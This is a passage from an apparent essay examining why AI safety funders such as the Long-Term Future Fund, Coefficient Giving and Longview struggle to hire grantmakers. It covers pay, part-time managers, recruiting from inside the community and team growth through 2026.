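Written criteria would still help outsiders, who have no friends at the fund to ask. Open Philanthropy published general criteria, but the CAIP author could not tell how it had applied them.

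The author wanted funders to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from mainstream foundations. The author said funders should keep the jobs open, advertise them on Washington job boards, and pay headhunters if they had no time to search themselves, and could cover the cost by giving slightly less in grants. The author thought it was a good time to recruit because changes in government and budget cuts had put many political and philanthropic staff out of work.

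### Why funders say hiring is hard

Oliver Habryka replied that the Long-Term Future Fund had struggled to hire for years. Plenty of capable people would advise a fund or work for it ten hours a week, but very few wanted a full-time grantmaking job. Judging a part-time candidate takes as long as judging a full-time one, but the fund gets about a quarter as much work. Part-timers also tend to leave sooner. Habryka thought high salaries were hard to offer because people are quick to suspect non-profits of self-dealing.

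The CAIP author asked whether 40 hours of recruiting would produce 100 hours of useful work or only 20. A new part-timer working ten hours a week would make up those 40 hours in a month, not counting training. If only one search in five succeeded, making up the recruiting time would take five months. Hiring part-timers could still be worthwhile, but a fund whose managers soon leave might gain little.

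The author also suggested hiring full-time staff from ordinary foundations to examine budgets, management and targets, with part-time specialists to advise on the science. This is a good answer to Habryka, because foundation staff have already chosen grantmaking as a career. The field would still need specialists, but each could help with more grants.

The author thought top non-profit salaries were still only about a third of top technology salaries. One donor was nervous about charities that pay fully competitive wages, because they saw accepting less as a sign of honesty, but this counted for only about 2% of their decision about where to donate. The CAIP author agreed that some sacrifice was good.

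Raising grantmakers' pay would cost little compared with the money they move. Longview Philanthropy's June 2026 job advertisement, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, offers $132,000 to more than $264,000 including pension contributions. Even $264,000 is less than 1% of the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects a new Coefficient grantmaker to move in a year. But the most sought-after technical candidates can earn millions at an AI company. Coefficient Giving said in March that it could not match this, though it was considering changes to make its pay more competitive.

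A grantmaker in AI governance gave three more defences to the April 2026 review of hiring needs. One was that a senior AI safety expert who becomes a grantmaker has to give up other valuable work. This explains why funders can't easily recruit more leading researchers, but it doesn't apply to someone at an ordinary foundation who isn't working on AI safety.

The grantmaker also said that experienced people from outside the community had not always been good choices. Funders often must choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced one who may not. Because qualities such as initiative don't depend on experience, the grantmaker thought it was usually safer to hire a young person and let them learn. That may be true, but the grantmaker gave no figures, and young insiders presumably don't always work out either.

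Lastly, the grantmaker argued that advocates learn less from their work than critics suppose, because feedback in politics is slow and weak and advocates often disagree about what helped. This is fair about long-term results, but an advocate does learn which officials matter, how a bill moves and whom congressional staff take seriously. 80,000 Hours reports often hearing grantmakers say that an applicant would not come across well on Capitol Hill. Experience there would help grantmakers make that judgement. The grantmaker who offered these defences had also started in grantmaking early, and so had an interest in believing that long experience matters less.

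### Graduates who do the job

Grantmakers' careers suggest that newcomers can learn the work quickly. Hazell joined Open Philanthropy after graduate school. It was his first full-time AI safety job and the only one open to him at the time. Muehlhauser named Hazell and three others his team hired during or soon after university, and said that within 18 months all four had moved a lot of money and helped shape the team's strategy. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel wrote that even junior grantmakers could help develop his team's strategy, because so much of it was unfinished.

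If a graduate can learn grantmaking on the job, someone with ten years at another foundation can presumably learn enough about AI safety. Longview seems to accept this, since it says it cares more about what recruits will know after three to six months than what they know when they apply. A good graduate might still learn faster or adapt more easily, but nobody has published a comparison.

Defenders can reply that the shortage is of managers, not beginners, since Hazell said Coefficient had little trouble attracting beginners. A grantmaker's judgement is also harder to check than a researcher's paper, so a busy manager can safely supervise only a few beginners. But this is a better argument for hiring outsiders than against it, because ordinary foundations could supply experienced managers.

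The graduates were not a broad sample of young people either. A commenter pointed out that all four of Muehlhauser's examples had been to Harvard or Oxford. In a 2026 rejection email, Coefficient told applicants that the stronger candidates had "meaningful prior exposure" to AI safety, biosecurity or similar fields, and had done well on an exercise that tested reasoning about probabilities and expected value. The exercise, like one of Open Philanthropy's work tests in 2018, may have favoured people from the EA community over experienced foundation officers.

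### What understaffing did to the Long-Term Future Fund

When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, she described what had happened as the fund grew faster than its staff. She had let people apply at any time instead of in three rounds a year, which she thought brought in good projects that other funders missed.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
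| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Money | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |

The managers had other jobs and generally worked for the fund three to ten hours a week. Several left. Bergal doesn't say how many managers there were at any one time, but six people working five hours a week would have had less than two hours for each application. In 2019, Habryka had thought that evaluating a stranger took five to ten hours beyond the ordinary review.

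Even so, the fund accepted a larger share of applications than before, though the applicants and the money available had also changed. The staff shortage mostly harmed the speed and quality of the process. The median reply took 29 days, but some people waited much longer, and Bergal apologised because the fund could not reliably meet urgent deadlines. An applicant who has to answer a job offer before the fund replies may take the job instead of waiting for a grant.

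Managers also stopped discussing most applications as a group. Usually one manager assessed an application and a second person, often Bergal, checked it. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". With fewer people looking at each application, one manager's unfamiliarity with a subject could matter more. Partly because it was overwhelmed, the fund also stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants, so outsiders had less chance to learn how its managers made decisions.

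Bergal partly blamed herself for the difficulty in hiring. She was not convinced that people doing good research should take on fund work, so she did not ask them very persuasively. A commenter asked why the fund did not put less weight on expertise. Bergal replied that weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent projects or missed serious problems. Because she could not tell when to trust their summaries, she felt she had to read the whole application herself.

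The commenter then proposed that junior staff learn to rate the possible harm from a grant, and that senior staff check only the riskier ones. This would save time if juniors could recognise risky grants, but they may be worst at judging those. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds said that trying out people he was less excited about had made him less keen to hire candidates near the hiring bar, and more interested in creating junior posts and adding managers.

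One former fund manager disagreed about the candidates. She thought the fund had recruited from too small a pool and that a fair number of people could do the job well with more time and support. She left for other work, and didn't return partly because she was sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Her view is good evidence for the critics because she saw the work from inside, although she didn't do the hiring.

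In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a full-time chair at a competitive salary, so it was willing to try at least one obvious remedy. But in 2026 the AI safety funder bulletin still listed only one full-time post at the fund.

### How fast the teams have grown

Larger funders have shown that vetting capacity can grow. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten between early 2025 and January 2026. Coefficient's technical AI safety team grew from one grant investigator to three in about a year, but its giving grew about as fast, so each investigator still handled about $50 million. Growing from one person to three is much easier than growing from 30 to 90, but these cases are evidence that suitable people can be found.

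Coefficient's wider growth was slower. Hazell estimated that its programme staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 by 2025. If every experienced grantmaker could train one recruit a year, a team could double annually, but this one took about three years to double. Hazell thought Coefficient had probably hired too slowly, which supports the claim that the shortage is partly self-inflicted.

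The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. After FTX collapsed in late 2022, other funders had good reason to doubt how much money would be available. A bad grantmaker can also do more damage than a bad junior analyst. Mendel's team planned to lower its hiring bar slightly in late 2025, but thought that lowering it a lot would do diffuse harm over the long term. He acknowledged that this might be the wrong choice. When Mendel got his own offer, the team had nobody else left to hire if he refused, so a strict bar can easily leave a post empty.

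Money is now growing faster than staff at some funders. Longview directed about $60 million in 2025 and could direct $350 million in 2026, by the bulletin's estimate. It has about 13 people working on AI safety. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours cited a forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies were publicly traded. Even 2% of the lower figure would be $740 million a year. If each grantmaker handled $30 million a year, that would take about 25 more grantmakers.

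Coefficient Giving planned to hire around 70 people across all its causes in 2026. In its spring round, it sought at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its work on catastrophic risks. It extended the deadline because it had too few applications, though more than 1,500 people eventually applied. By summer it was also hiring recruiters, including headhunters, which is close to what the CAIP author had proposed a year earlier.

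### Whether growth brought in outsiders

Funders have started to ask for political experience more clearly. The CAIP author had complained that a US policy specialist job Longview advertised in 2025 could have gone to someone who had only done research. Longview's 2026 advertisement lists government, political campaigns, advocacy and grantmaking as possible backgrounds for strong candidates. It also accepts think tank research, so political experience is still not required.

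Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney to lead its work on US policy and build a team that includes grantmakers. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, so he has the kind of experience the critics wanted. Although he came from a new profession, he was already well connected to Coefficient, where a former colleague, Matt Clancy, ran another fund.

Some recruitment methods still favour insiders. In its July 2026 update, Coefficient offered $5,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire. People tend to refer those they know, so the bonus is more likely to bring in able people near the network than a foundation officer nobody there has met. Longview planned to fill some senior posts in 2026, including one advising AI safety donors, without advertising them on its website.

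New training has a similar limit. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes fellows working as junior grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team. A manager can watch them investigate real grants before hiring them, but they must first get through the fellowship's own selection. A course would be open to more people, and Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, mentions that she was preparing one with BlueDot on the basics of AI safety grantmaking.

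Peter Slattery, replying to Muehlhauser, suggested letting many more people start by making very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who chose well. A funder could give 20 people $25,000 each to grant out, a total of half a million dollars, or less than 2% of what one Coefficient grantmaker moves in a year. The results might take years to appear, but managers could read the candidates' reasons for their choices much sooner. Someone from an ordinary foundation could then show good judgement without knowing anyone in the field.

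None of the funders appears to have published how many of its new grantmakers came from outside the community, or whether those recruits chose different grantees. In November 2026 Longview Philanthropy listed ten people on its AI grantmaking team. Only one of their descriptions mentioned US AI policy, although Longview had hoped to hire up to three people for that work over the summer. The new hires may not have started yet, or Longview may again have hired fewer people than it wanted.
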